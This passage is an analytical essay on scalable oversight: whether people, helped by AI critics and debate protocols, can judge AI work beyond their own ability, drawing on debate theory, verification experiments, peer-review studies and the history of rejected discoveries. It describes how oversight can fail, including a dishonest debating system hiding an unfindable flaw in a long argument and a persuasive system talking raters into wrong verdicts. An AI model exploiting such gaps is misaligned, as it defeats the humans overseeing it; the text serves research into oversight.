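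One programmer in the discussion said the advantage of checking over producing depends on what he is checking. He can review a colleague's finished code much faster than he could write it. But he often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build unless he knows the whole plan, and he may have to wait months to see whether customers use it. He doubts he could judge the company's direction at all without making the decisions himself.

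### The time that checking takes

Leike and Christiano's argument seems strongest in mathematics, because a complete proof contains everything a judge needs to confirm it step by step. But longer proofs take longer to check, and even a short theorem may have an extremely long proof.

In a system that proves no false statements, some provable statements of *n* symbols have no proof within 2ⁿ symbols. This follows from the halting problem. If every provable statement had a proof that short, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by generating every text up to that length and checking whether one of them was a proof. "This program halts" is one such statement, and whenever it is true, a record of the program's run until it stops proves it. So the computer could decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. The same reasoning rules out every other limit that a computer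 could calculate from *n*, however fast the limit grows.

These statements may be very different from the ones mathematicians care about, many of which have short proofs. But length becomes a practical obstacle well before such extremes. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 23 working years to read a proof of 17 million lines.

A reader of Wentworth's essay mentioned a mathematical way to check a proof without reading all of it. By the PCP theorem, a computer can rewrite a formal proof, at somewhat greater length, so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols will catch a false claim at least half the time. Repeating the test makes the checker more confident. But somebody first has to state the claim in a formal language, and the checker learns nothing about why it is true. Another reader objected that computing power is irrelevant, because for most real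 tasks people don't know how to check the answer at all. For example, nobody can write down a calculation, even an impractically slow one, that would identify the refrigerator that suits them best.

AI also changes how the effort of checking compares with the effort of producing. Leike's figures of 1,000 hours and 12 hours are for a human author and human referees. In First Proof's October round, GPT-6 Astra's answers cost a few dollars each, and thirty experts spent two days grading the round. Judging a proof may have taken less skill than finding it, but it took far more human time.

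### Which tasks each argument covers

Wei says the asymmetry does not hold for every task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. It is easy to propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

People can make some tasks easier to check by doing work in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics competition, and with enough test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it. But someone has to write the answer key, and no one has written one when an AI system answers an open question.

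Wei also proposes verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely follows real quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than merely passed or failed. He notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. If the rule holds, AI systems will overtake people first on tasks where judges are least needed.

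| Kind of task | Example | What a judge can confirm | Whose argument fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer has a short certificate | Factors of a large number | The answer itself, almost at once | Leike, Christiano and Wei |
| The answer has a long argument | A proof of 1,000 pages | Each step, if she has the time and knows the field | Leike and Christiano, until the time runs out |
| The answer must have no hidden flaw | A secure program | Any flaw that somebody finds, but not that none remain | Christiano on single flaws, Wentworth on the whole |
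| The effects appear late | A diet or a drug | Early effects only | Wentworth |
| The judge can't say exactly what she wants | A research strategy | Whatever she thinks to ask about | Wentworth |

Leike's later writing is consistent with this division. He had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic about alignment in general, but he reported in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had made little progress in 2025 on supervising "hard fuzzy tasks", which he says include alignment research. He expected people to be able to follow the work of an automated researcher about as good as they are, because it would fall within their expertise. He considered supervising AI systems whose actions people no longer understand an unsolved problem.

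## The argument that AI help keeps human judges competent

Leike hopes that AI assistants will extend the checking margin, because a judge who cannot assess a whole answer may still be able to settle a narrow dispute about it. If a critic objects to one step of a thousand-step proof, the judge has to read only that step and whatever it relies on. In the bell-curve model, her skill then has to match the hardest disputed step, and the level of the whole answer matters much less. For example, the model gives 0.3 unaided judges for an answer at level four, but if no single step in it is above level two, 228 people could settle any dispute about it.

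In First Proof's Problem 5, ChatGPT cited a theorem that leaves out some starting states. If a critic pointed this out, a mathematician from another area could look up the theorem and compare it with the line that uses it, and she would probably see that the critic was right.

### One disputed line

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to find such disputes. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever system wins.

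Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries, two systems disagree about the total, and the judge has time for only one addition. System A writes down the running total after every entry. System B computes its own running totals and compares them with A's. They match up to line 699, where both are 48,316. Entry 700 is 687, and A's total on line 700 is 49,103, so B names that line. The judge reads entry 700 and A's totals on lines 699 and 700. She adds 687 to 48,316, gets 49,003, and rules against A.

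All of A's later totals are also 100 too high, but B would lose by naming one of them. Line 701 correctly adds the next entry to the wrong number on line 700, so the judge would find no mistake there. B has to name the line where A made the mistake. There must be such a line if A's final total is wrong, because correct additions from a correct start give a correct total. If A has made no mistake, every line passes the judge's check and B loses whichever one it names. The system with the right answer can therefore always win, as long as it can do the sum.

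Instead of writing out every line, A can state the total after entry 512. B can then say which half it disputes, and A can state the total at the midpoint of that half. After ten halvings, the judge has only one addition to check.

The judge's work grows very slowly as the calculation gets longer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits to check a calculation made of *s* simple logical operations. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the operation that B disputes, and the other three are the two inputs and the output that A claimed for it.

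### What the theory assumes

Adding up a ledger requires no human judgement, but most professional work does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extends the idea to calculations that consult human opinion, for example on whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. It proves that if such a calculation can settle a question in *T* steps, a debate can settle it with a number of human judgements that does not grow with *T*. The honest system does work of the order of *T* log *T*, not much more than solving the problem takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest system and the judge. A person training an AI to write contracts could read a few sentences of each one, however long the contract was.

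The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The argument consists of steps that people could have checked one by one, given enough time.
- The systems can predict very accurately how people would judge each step.
- The judge can question separate copies of each system that have no contact with one another, which makes it harder to keep up a lie.
- The judge gives the correct verdict on the one step she sees.

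A second theorem relaxes the last assumption by allowing human opinion to vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. System A leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If system B objects, people rate the study, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the review. But even in the simplest case, the protocol in their proof requires A's prediction to be accurate to about one part in 600, and checking that takes about 20 million ratings of a single disputed step. A usable version could offer only a much weaker guarantee.

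The second theorem also treats the raters' opinion as the truth. If most raters misjudge a kind of step, a system that predicts their mistake wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judges are wrong about some questions.

### Ruling on single errors

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 tested whether weak AI judges could pick the right answer when stronger models argued. AI systems then, such as CriticGPT, also helped people find flaws in AI output. The models in this work are now far behind the best ones, so the newer experiments are more informative.

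Marro and colleagues designed their protocol for a time when people can no longer write an answer key. It relies on witnesses, such as a counterexample to one lemma in a 50-page proof.

In the protocol, an AI model writes a question and its own answer. The other models look for faults in both, and a single confirmed fault removes the question. The other models then answer the remaining questions. The model that wrote the question either accepts another model's answer or claims, with evidence, that the answer contains an error, that the question is defective, or that the answer is too obscure to check in the time available. The two models may then argue for up to five turns each. The six uninvolved models vote on the claim, and if they disagree, people rule on that claim alone.

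The results give each model a rating, much as chess results give each player one. The probability that an answer survives is 1/(1 + e^−(β − θ)), where β is the strength of the answering model and θ is the difficulty of the question. Half the answers survive when β equals θ, and 88% survive when β is greater by 2. Fitting this formula to the results gives both β and θ, so nobody has to label a question as hard.

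Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in 44 areas of mathematics. The models wrote 352 questions and produced 1,819 answers to them. The models that wrote the questions disputed about a third of the answers. Models then voted on these critiques, unanimously upholding 566 and unanimously rejecting 10, which left 44 for people to decide. The human adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including AI. The final ranking of the models matched their results in three mathematics competitions fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85.

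They then had each of the eight models replace the human adjudicators. GPT-3.5, the weakest, reproduced the ranking of answering models exactly, and five others swapped only one pair of neighbouring models. Marro and colleagues conclude that weak judges can rule reliably on strong models. But people had ruled on only 44 of the 1,897 pairs behind the ranking, so even poor rulings could hardly have changed it. Nearly all the critiques that the panel agreed on were also right, so a judge who upheld them all would have looked excellent.

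Another of their analyses bears more directly on the checking margin. It treated the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as correct. By that standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly but judged about 95% of the critiques correctly. Across the eight models, accuracy ranged from 88% to 96% on critiques and from 16% to 99% on answers. This is evidence that judging an alleged error takes much less skill than answering the question, at least for AI judges on questions of this kind. But many of the published examples are at the level of a graduate course. One asks for the singular points and the genus of a plane curve, and a specialist could judge the whole answer without help.

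An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge. They tested how often this happens by looking for surviving answers to the same question that contradict each other, since at least one of them must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found 160 such pairs among 3,779, or 4.2%. The share was between 14% and 18% in pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% in pairs between the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues infer that stronger critics let fewer errors through. However, two models that make the same mistake do not contradict each other, so this test cannot detect an error that all the strong models share.

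### Fewer wrong answers for experts to read

A company or journal with thousands of AI answers instead needs to filter out most of the wrong ones without losing the few that are right. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that does this by looking for specific errors.

OSVerify's proposer splits a solution in two, splits the halves again, and searches the whole text and each piece for possible errors. Its validator takes one alleged error at a time, together with the full solution, and judges 16 times whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if any alleged error gets enough "serious" verdicts to reach a set threshold. The usual alternative, voting, asks a model 16 times whether the whole solution is right and counts the answers.

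Nie and colleagues compared the two methods on three sets of proofs that people had already marked valid or invalid. They used weak models as checkers to imitate a future in which problems are too hard for whoever is checking them. Both methods had to keep at least 95% of the valid solutions. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions that reached human reviewers by 46% on average. The reduction was 52% on problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition and 34% on research problems from the first two rounds of First Proof. Training the validator further raised the average reduction to 57%.

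If one AI answer in twenty is right, experts without a filter would read 20 answers for each valid one they find. Based on the First Proof result, they would read about 14 with voting and about nine with OSVerify. These figures count answers, and nobody measured the reviewers' time. The invalid answers that pass the filter may well have the subtlest errors, which take longest to reject.

Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds for this comparison on the same solutions they then scored. In a fairer trial on the Putnam problems, they set the thresholds on separate valid solutions. With a 5% limit on rejecting valid solutions, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none of either.

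On research problems, 42% of the invalid solutions still passed, so experts are still needed. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a checker does better when judging a specific alleged error than a whole answer. When gpt-oss-120b judged whole First Proof solutions, it ranked a random invalid solution below a random valid one 68% of the time. When it judged alleged errors, it ranked a serious error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time.

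Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify, now running on the best commercial models, in real research. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The papers' main conclusions held after corrections.

They then paired OSVerify with an AI problem-solver on three open statements in relative Langlands duality, part of a large web of conjectures that connects number theory with geometry and symmetry. Two of the statements concern an algebra built from a space with symmetries. The first is that multiplication in the algebra gives the same result in either order, and the second is that a version of the algebra with an extra parameter varies regularly with that parameter. Mathematicians had proved the third statement, about how certain operations fail to commute, only under additional conditions. OSVerify rejected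 failed attempts and passed the final proofs, which human experts then confirmed.

Shurui Liu, one of the people behind OSVerify, had co-written the paper that states all three as conjectures, and he wrote up the proofs. So a leading specialist was available to judge the proofs. The Langlands cases are good evidence that AI help makes such a specialist more productive, but they don't show that someone with less knowledge could have replaced him.

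*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes one mathematician's trial that suggests how the help might work in ordinary practice. He asked AI systems to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. They flagged a mistake in each of five papers, and all five mistakes were real. Some of the flags were counterexamples to published theorems. One mistake was in a 2023 paper of his own, and his co-author had already noticed it. He writes that he can verify a flag in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

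None of these experiments compared people with AI help to similar people without it. Any estimate of how much the help adds to a human judge's margin is therefore still a guess, and most of the numbers come from AI judges standing in for people.

### Flaws that nobody can point to

In the ledger, B can find the bad line by redoing the sum, but some false arguments have a flaw that the other side has no practical way to find. Suppose System A multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, one of which ends in 7, and publishes only the product. Somewhere in a long argument, A then claims that no factor of this number ends in 7. The prime ending in 7 is a witness against the claim, and any judge could check it with a single division. But only A can produce it, because B would have to factor the number to find it, which is practically impossible.

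When two AIs, A and B, debate before a human judge, B may be sure that A's conclusion is false but unable to say which of a thousand plausible steps is wrong. B can then tell the judge only that there is a mistake somewhere, which is too broad a claim for the judge to settle. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem in 2020.

The 2023 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the whole argument consists of steps that people could check and that the honest system can carry out itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable systems may reach conclusions by methods that leave no record of such steps. They don't know of a version of debate that covers these conclusions and still lets the honest side win with a practical amount of computation.

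Marro's protocol partly addresses this problem by allowing a claim of obscurity. If an answer leaves out something the judge needs, the critic can object to the omission without finding an error. In the example, A would have to explain why no factor ends in 7, and could not give a sound reason. The drawback, which Leike accepted, is that judges also reject correct answers whose producers cannot explain them.

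### Helpers with the same blind spots

A critic helps only if it finds errors the judge would miss. If two systems trained in similar ways both accept the same false theorem, neither will dispute it, and a debate between them won't alert the judge to the error.

Nie and colleagues found some evidence of such shared errors. When they asked the same model for 64 verdicts on each whole solution instead of 16, voting did not improve on either the Putnam or the First Proof problems. Extra votes correct random slips, but this model kept repeating the same mistakes. OSVerify did better with the same model by changing what the model looked at, so some blind spots come from the way of searching. OSVerify also found an error that people and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed in a draft proof of a number theory conjecture. Strong reviewers can therefore share a blind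 spot, and another AI method can sometimes find what they miss.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to debate because it assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They study what a judge can learn from a single system that she does not trust. Their main case is an answer that rests on many human judgements and would stay the same if a few of them were wrong. Suppose up to 2% of the judgements could be wrong without changing the answer. If more than 2% are wrong, checking 150 at random will find at least one mistake about 95% of the time. In the full method, the system must also prove that it combined the judgements correctly.

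Random checks suit a survey or a large set of ratings, but not a mathematical proof, where one false step can invalidate it all. An earlier theorem also rules out any single-system method that works for every calculation involving outside judgements. So the judge of a proof still needs someone or something to find the bad step.

### Persuasive systems

Debate could also fail because the better arguer wins even when it is wrong. Persuasion matters little in the ledger, where the judge adds two numbers and ignores everything else the systems wrote. But in the caffeine review, the disputed step is whether a flaw in a study is serious, and a fluent system might talk a rater into the wrong answer. The risk is probably greatest for the people AI help is supposed to add to the pool of judges, such as the computer scientists who deferred to an AI model on questions just outside their own topic.

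A judge can go wrong even when the facts are clear, as in one dispute that Marro and colleagues reproduce. An answer had confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator. The critic pointed this out, and the answering model politely admitted it. The instructions said that a concession confirms the critic's claim, and the other models on the panel upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 ruled for the answering model, even though its written reasons accepted that the critique was valid. One case cannot show whether the courteous tone caused the mistake. Because the panel was not unanimous, the dispute went to a person.

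Developers can reduce the risk by showing the judge only the disputed step, the evidence against it and the material it relies on, and leaving out the arguments. This works when the step is a line of algebra or a computer-checked proof. It works less well when the dispute is about whether a legal precedent applies, because the arguments are most of what the judge has to assess.

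## Whether people can judge work they could not have produced

An AI critic can point to a suspicious line in a proof, but a person still has to understand the line to decide whether it is correct. So how far people can judge work beyond what they could produce matters even to those who expect AI to do most of the checking. Several professions already assume that people can judge some work they could not have produced. Journal editors choose between papers in subjects they have never worked in, members of grant committees rank projects they could not run, and some sports coaches never played the sport they coach. A coach's success is weak evidence that people can judge correctness, because her team's results soon show her whether she was right, while a journal referee may never learn that she missed an error.

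### Fluency without practice

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, think that people who can judge work they could not have produced share a skill, which they call *interactional expertise* (*Expertise revisited I*, 2015). It is the ability to talk about a field as its specialists do, and a person can acquire it through years of conversation with them, without ever doing the work. Collins and Evans argue that such a person can make technical judgements as well as the specialists can, and that peer review would be impossible without this kind of expertise. They also make a stronger conjecture, which they accept may be wrong, that nobody could tell such a person from someone who does the work in a test that uses only language.

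Collins is their best example. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years among physicists building gravitational-wave detectors, although he could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO, about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the team enough to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish thought it had, because the prototype had already reduced noise to about the level the project needed, and a detector 100 times as long would be about 100 times as sensitive. Collins asked whether the prototype had recycled its laser light, as the large detectors would have to. It had not, and Barish agreed that recycling could bring new noise, though he considered it an engineering problem.

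The question exposed a gap in Barish's argument, and few people outside physics could have asked it. But Collins was partly relying on a disaffected LIGO scientist's objections, and the large detectors eventually worked.

In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes a test of his own expertise. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, and Collins and a second physicist from the field answered them. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers and tried to work out which were Collins's. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. It helped him that the rules banned mathematical questions and that the organisers edited signs of personal style out of the answers. The test also measured only whether he could explain things that the physicists already understood. A referee has to decide whether something new is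 correct, and in physics that often means checking a calculation, which Collins could not do.

The second test, in 2015, is more informative because people marked the answers as well as writing them. A physicist set eight new questions for three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work, and Collins himself. Several groups then marked each anonymous set of answers out of 32.

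| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two physicists in other fields | Marks from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers | 19 | 18 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 18 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
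| Collins | 25 | 18 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists gave their colleagues marks eight points higher than they gave the astronomers. The two physicists from other fields put the gap at four points, and one of them marked almost at random. Social scientists who did not know the subject gave everyone roughly the same mark. So a doctorate in physics was not enough to judge this branch of physics well, even on questions whose answers the specialists knew.

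Collins separated the physicists from the astronomers by ten points, more than the specialists did. Although the groups were tiny, this is some evidence that people can judge work they could not have produced, since he could not practise the science himself. But he also gave low marks to some correct answers. One question asked why a future detector should be underground, and Collins was sure that he was right and all the physicists were wrong. After many inquiries, he learned that his answer had been correct ten years earlier but that physicists had since changed their minds. A judge with outdated knowledge is most likely to reject correct work in the fastest-moving fields, and AI systems may make fields move faster. Collins thinks that recognising a right answer shows nearly as much understanding as giving one, which suggests that people can judge only slightly better work than they can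 produce.

Collins thinks he has also lost his sense of whom to take seriously, which will be harder to recover. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber claimed to have found a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked scientists in the field about the paper and found that only he had read it. Weber's reputation had fallen so low that his colleagues ignored a paper that would have looked to outsiders like a possible Nobel prize. Judging work by its author's reputation saves experts a great deal of time, but they can't do this with AI answers, because a single model may produce both sound and unsound proofs.

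### Errors planted in manuscripts

Researchers have tested reviewers by putting errors into manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers find. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent a manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors to 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest of these experiments, which gave similar results. The researchers sent three test papers, each with nine major errors of method and five minor ones, to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

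Between the papers, some of the reviewers took a training course or worked through a teaching package. According to Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of ten trials, trained reviewers found 3.25 out of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7, but the evidence for this small difference is weak. ASAPbio, an organisation that works on scientific publishing, reports that the benefit had disappeared six months later.

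These counts may make referees look worse than they are. In another *BMJ* experiment the editors inserted eight errors, and none of about 300 reviewers reported more than five. One of them wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, recommended against publication and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. A referee who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. But this explains only part of the result, because the *BMJ* reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed that its randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

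Reviewers don't need to be able to judge work beyond what they could produce to spot biased randomisation, which is a textbook fault. Many of these reviewers could probably have designed a trial without it. The bell-curve model assumes that specialists can judge any work at their own level, but ordinary refereeing falls well short of that. If a paper has one major error and each of three referees has a 29% chance of finding it, the average on the first *BMJ* paper, all three will miss it 36% of the time, and more often if they tend to miss the same errors.

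Time is probably part of the reason. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners are allowed fewer hours per application after a promotion. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. First Proof's paid referees had short proofs and two days set aside to review them, which put them in a much better position than a typical journal referee.

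It is also hard to know in advance who will referee well. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. *Peer Review*, a later article, reports that the study found no type of formal training or experience that predicted good reviews. If editors' ratings are a fair measure, an editor can't tell how many people are able to judge a paper by counting those with the right credentials.

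### Confirming steps and noticing gaps

Mathematical refereeing is usually slow and careful, but it can still fail. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. Referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on it but could not certify the whole proof, according to The Indian Express. They found no fatal error, and the head of the panel said they were 99% certain the proof was right. They could follow the steps they read, but there were too many steps and too much computing to check. Hales later had a computer check the whole proof.

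The other case concerns the abc conjecture, which is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*, such as 5 + 27 = 32. The different primes that divide any of these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is slightly smaller than *c*. The conjecture is that for any fixed power greater than 1, *c* exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of about 500 pages, based on a theory he had developed largely alone, with its own vocabulary. Few number theorists were willing to take the months or years needed to learn the theory.

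In 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. They concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12, does not follow and that small changes could not repair the proof. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory by treating objects as identical when the theory keeps them distinct. A small group of mathematicians accepts the proof, and the journal of Mochizuki's own institute published it in 2021, but most experts doubt it.

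The dispute over Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is a difficult case for people who hope that AI critics will help humans judge work further beyond what they could produce themselves. Scholze and Stix narrowed a disagreement about 500 pages to a single step, as a critic in an AI debate should. This did not settle the dispute, because judging the step requires understanding the theory behind it, and the two sides disagree about what the theory means. When a proof relies on a new theory, a single disputed step may be as hard to judge as the whole proof.

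Hales's referees had to confirm a great many steps. A judge may also have to notice that something is missing, which is a different kind of task because she has to know what should be there. ChatGPT's error on First Proof's Problem 5 was partly an omission, since its answer did not address the starting states that the cited theorem leaves out.

AI reviewers have more trouble detecting omissions than other errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. His first set of errors was too easy, so he made harder ones by deleting information as well as changing it. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers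 had reported all their measures, along with the details of the plan they had registered in advance, and no system flagged the omission. Without this information, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

Litvak did not measure how many of the systems' other complaints were false, and he checked only some of the scoring by hand. His strongest evidence is the pattern, which other researchers have also seen. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI systems that check clinical notes, finds that these systems miss omissions far more often than other errors. It contrasts this with an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, so people seem to be about equally poor at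 noticing gaps and mistakes.

A checklist can help a great deal. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, gave 119 reports of medical trials to junior researchers who had never refereed one. After short training, each used an online tool that asked whether each piece of information readers need was in the report. The junior researchers found 86% of the incompletely reported items, whereas the journals' own referees had mentioned only 20%. They also wrongly flagged 39% of the complete items, compared with 23% for the referees. The comparison favors the beginners, because nobody had asked the referees to check each item. Still, people with little experience outperformed experts at a task that someone else had broken into questions. But a checklist covers only the omissions somebody has thought of, and an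 original proof may have a new kind of gap.

### Errors that become rare

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target, as airport staff search bags for weapons. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Searchers who rarely find a target become quicker to decide that an image doesn't contain one.

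Experience does not protect people from missing more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in their daily work than in that session. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when targets were rare, perhaps because its task was easy.

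Checking an argument differs from searching an image, but the few experiments with AI-related work give similar results. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked AI agents' work, some of which contained defects that caused no visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only one of 11 when it had done one task correctly since that failure. They were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not lower their confidence. The results suggest that a single success may be enough to make a reviewer less careful, though the numbers are small.

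Adding more reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses. But in one experiment, where only 10% of the cases were targets and each person missed more than half of them, larger groups did no better, because a majority is likely to miss a target that each member is likely to miss. If each of 15 people independently misses a target 55% of the time, the majority will miss it about 65% of the time.

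Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was mixing in short periods when targets were common and telling people how they had done. It also caused more false alarms. The equivalent for AI work would be to plant known errors among the answers that reviewers check. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases of this kind was no better than having two people read every scan.

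Because of this effect, making an AI system more accurate does not reduce missed errors in proportion. Suppose people review 10,000 AI answers and miss errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. If half the answers are wrong, they miss 7% of 5,000 errors, or 350. If 1% are wrong, they miss 30% of 100 errors, or 30. The number of errors falls fiftyfold, but the number missed falls only about twelvefold. Naito argues that undetected errors will increase if the volume of AI work grows faster than its error rate falls. In this example, they would increase once the volume had grown more than about twelvefold, even though the error rate had fallen fiftyfold.

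Approved answers are still much more reliable in the second case, with only 0.3% wrong instead of about 6.5%. Most of this improvement comes from the system, and reviewers contribute less than before. That may be acceptable for ordinary work, but where one bad answer could do great harm, people would be relying on review when reviewers are least alert.

### How wide the margin is

The margin by which work can exceed a judge's own ability seems to depend on whether she is rejecting an answer, which requires understanding one flaw, or certifying it, which requires being sure there are none. When she only has to confirm a flaw that someone else has found, the margin is probably a standard deviation or more, unless only people who know a new theory can understand the flaw, as in the dispute over the abc conjecture.

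People can, at best, certify a whole argument only slightly better than one they could have produced. A specialist who works on the exact topic, knows the recent literature and has enough time may be able to certify work somewhat better than her own. Collins's marking is the most encouraging evidence for this, but it comes from one unusual person and from questions with settled answers.

Under ordinary conditions, people often cannot reliably judge work above their own level. Referees with limited time miss most major errors in work at their own level, physicists outside a specialty can barely tell its experts from its amateurs, and people checking a system that is nearly always right stop looking carefully. In the bell-curve model, all of these amount to a negative margin, meaning that people can reliably judge only work below their own level. These estimates are rough because none of the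 experiments gave the same people work at several levels above their own and counted the errors they missed.

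## Whether experts recognise a correct result that has no precedent

Referees who overlook errors approve flawed work, but experts also reject correct work, and not always because they lack skill. A judge who can follow every step of an argument may still reject its conclusion because nothing like it has ever turned out to be true.

In his 1961 paper *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*, the American sociologist Bernard Barber argued that scientists' own resistance to new ideas deserved as much attention as the opposition of churches and governments, which historians had written about at length. He attributed this resistance to, among other things, scientists' attachment to existing theories and methods, their religious beliefs and their deference to reputation. In one of his examples, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science received a paper by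 the physicist Lord Rayleigh without his name on it. The committee took the author for a crank and rejected the paper, but found merit in it after learning who had written it.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. Some of his evidence was old. The historian Naomi Oreskes writes in *Continental Drift* that map-makers had noticed since the seventeenth century how well the edges of the continents fit together, and that nineteenth-century scientists had found very similar fossils and rocks on distant continents. Most geologists explained the fossils by supposing that land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk.

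In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes disputes the textbook account that geologists rejected drift because nobody could say what moved the continents. The forces Wegener suggested were indeed far too weak, but European geologists also knew that the mechanism was missing and were receptive much earlier, whereas the Americans were united against drift and even called it unscientific. According to Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*, she thinks the theory would have required American geologists to give up their deepest beliefs and their way of doing geology.

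Other writers, including some quoted by Pellegrini (2019), say that continental drift was ahead of its time. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, replies that geologists badly needed a new theory. The discovery of radioactive heat had undermined the view that mountains form as the Earth cools and shrinks. Geologists also knew that continents consist of light rock floating on denser rock, so a land bridge could hardly have sunk. No single meeting decided the matter either, though many accounts say that a symposium of petroleum geologists in 1926 turned Americans against Wegener. *American Intransigence* (2007) points out that Americans had already discussed drift extensively, and argues that the symposium's papers were too weak to justify rejecting it.

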